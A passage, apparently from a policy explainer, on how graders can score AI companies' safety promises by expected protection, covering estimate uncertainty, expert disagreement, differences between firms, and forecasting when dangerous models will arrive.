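An error in the estimated chance of success affects the score of an ambitious promise more. If the grader's estimate is off by 0.1, A's score changes by 0.04 and B's by 0.09. The grader can check how large an error would change the ranking. B overtakes A only if B's chance of success is above 0.42, so a grader who thinks the true figure is between 0.02 and 0.3 can be confident that A offers more expected protection. The order of C and D is much less certain. If the grader thinks the chance that D's developer would obey its stop rule is between 0.2 and 0.7, D's score could range from 0.25 to 0.66.

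Publishing these ranges would be more useful than reporting the grade to three decimal places. Several graders can also make independent estimates. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying more than 20 experts where possible and reporting how much they disagree, though they note that few people have the relevant expertise. A wide spread may mean that the safeguard's feasibility is uncertain, or that the experts have different versions of it in mind.

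A grader's pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If a respected grader gives a developer a 2% chance of reaching SL5, the developer's security team may find it harder to get funding for the work, and the forecast will then look accurate. The grader can reduce this risk by publishing one estimate for the developer's present effort and another for a serious attempt.

### Comparing different companies

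Two companies can publish identical promises and deserve different scores for expected protection. A rich company with an experienced security team might have a 0.3 chance of reaching SL4 in time, and a smaller one a 0.05 chance. A stolen model is equally dangerous whoever built it, so the smaller company should score lower, even if that seems unfair. A grader who wants to recognise the smaller company's effort can report it separately.

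The pace of development also affects the score. If a company postpones its next model, it is more likely to finish the safeguard in time, even though its promise hasn't changed. Scoring by expected protection raises the grade in this case, as it should, while a text-only rule leaves it the same.

To compare companies fairly, a grader also has to use the same tests and dates for all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the existing safeguards of four models under identical conditions and proposes a minimum standard based on defences that developers already use.

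Dates are harder, because a company can make its promise look feasible by predicting that its dangerous model is a long way off. Under the code of practice, the European Commission asks developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a Commission taskforce has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. If the Commission published one, graders could use it as a starting point for every developer, and ask any company that expected to reach the threshold much later than its competitors to explain why.
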